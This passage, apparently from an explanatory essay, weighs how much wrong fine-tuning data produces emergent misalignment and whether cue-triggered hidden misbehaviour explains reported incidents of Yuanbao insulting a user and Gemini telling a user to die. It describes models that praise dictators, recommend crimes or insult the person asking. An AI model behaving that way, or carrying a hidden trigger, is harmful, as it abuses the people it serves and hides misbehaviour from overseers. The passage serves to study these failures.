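Companies do not deliberately train assistants on thousands of bad answers, and accidental errors would usually be a small part of the data. In the mixtures Wang and colleagues tested, misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of health advice or 75 per cent of code was wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent was wrong, a level at which the tests found no misbehaviour. A small share of bad data could therefore make a hostile character easier to bring out without visibly changing the model's behaviour, but a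 small rise in one feature is far from enough to produce an insult.

An assistant that was misaligned in 6 per cent of its answers would not stay in public use for long. The reported insults are much rarer, so hidden misbehaviour triggered by a cue is a better explanation than the original form of emergent misalignment. Ye and colleagues found datasets with unexpected side effects, which suggests that post-training data from many sources could produce such misbehaviour by accident. But a cue should affect everyone who uses it. If an ordinary request to fix an emoji feature had been enough to make Yuanbao insult a user, other people with similar requests would probably have been insulted too.

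The character that returns in these experiments is also usually a villain who praises dictators or recommends crimes, and none of the studies counted insults to the person asking. Gemini's message telling Vidhay Reddy to die would fit among these answers. Yuanbao sounded more like someone tired of being asked, so the sarcasm features are a more promising place to look for that voice than the toxic persona.
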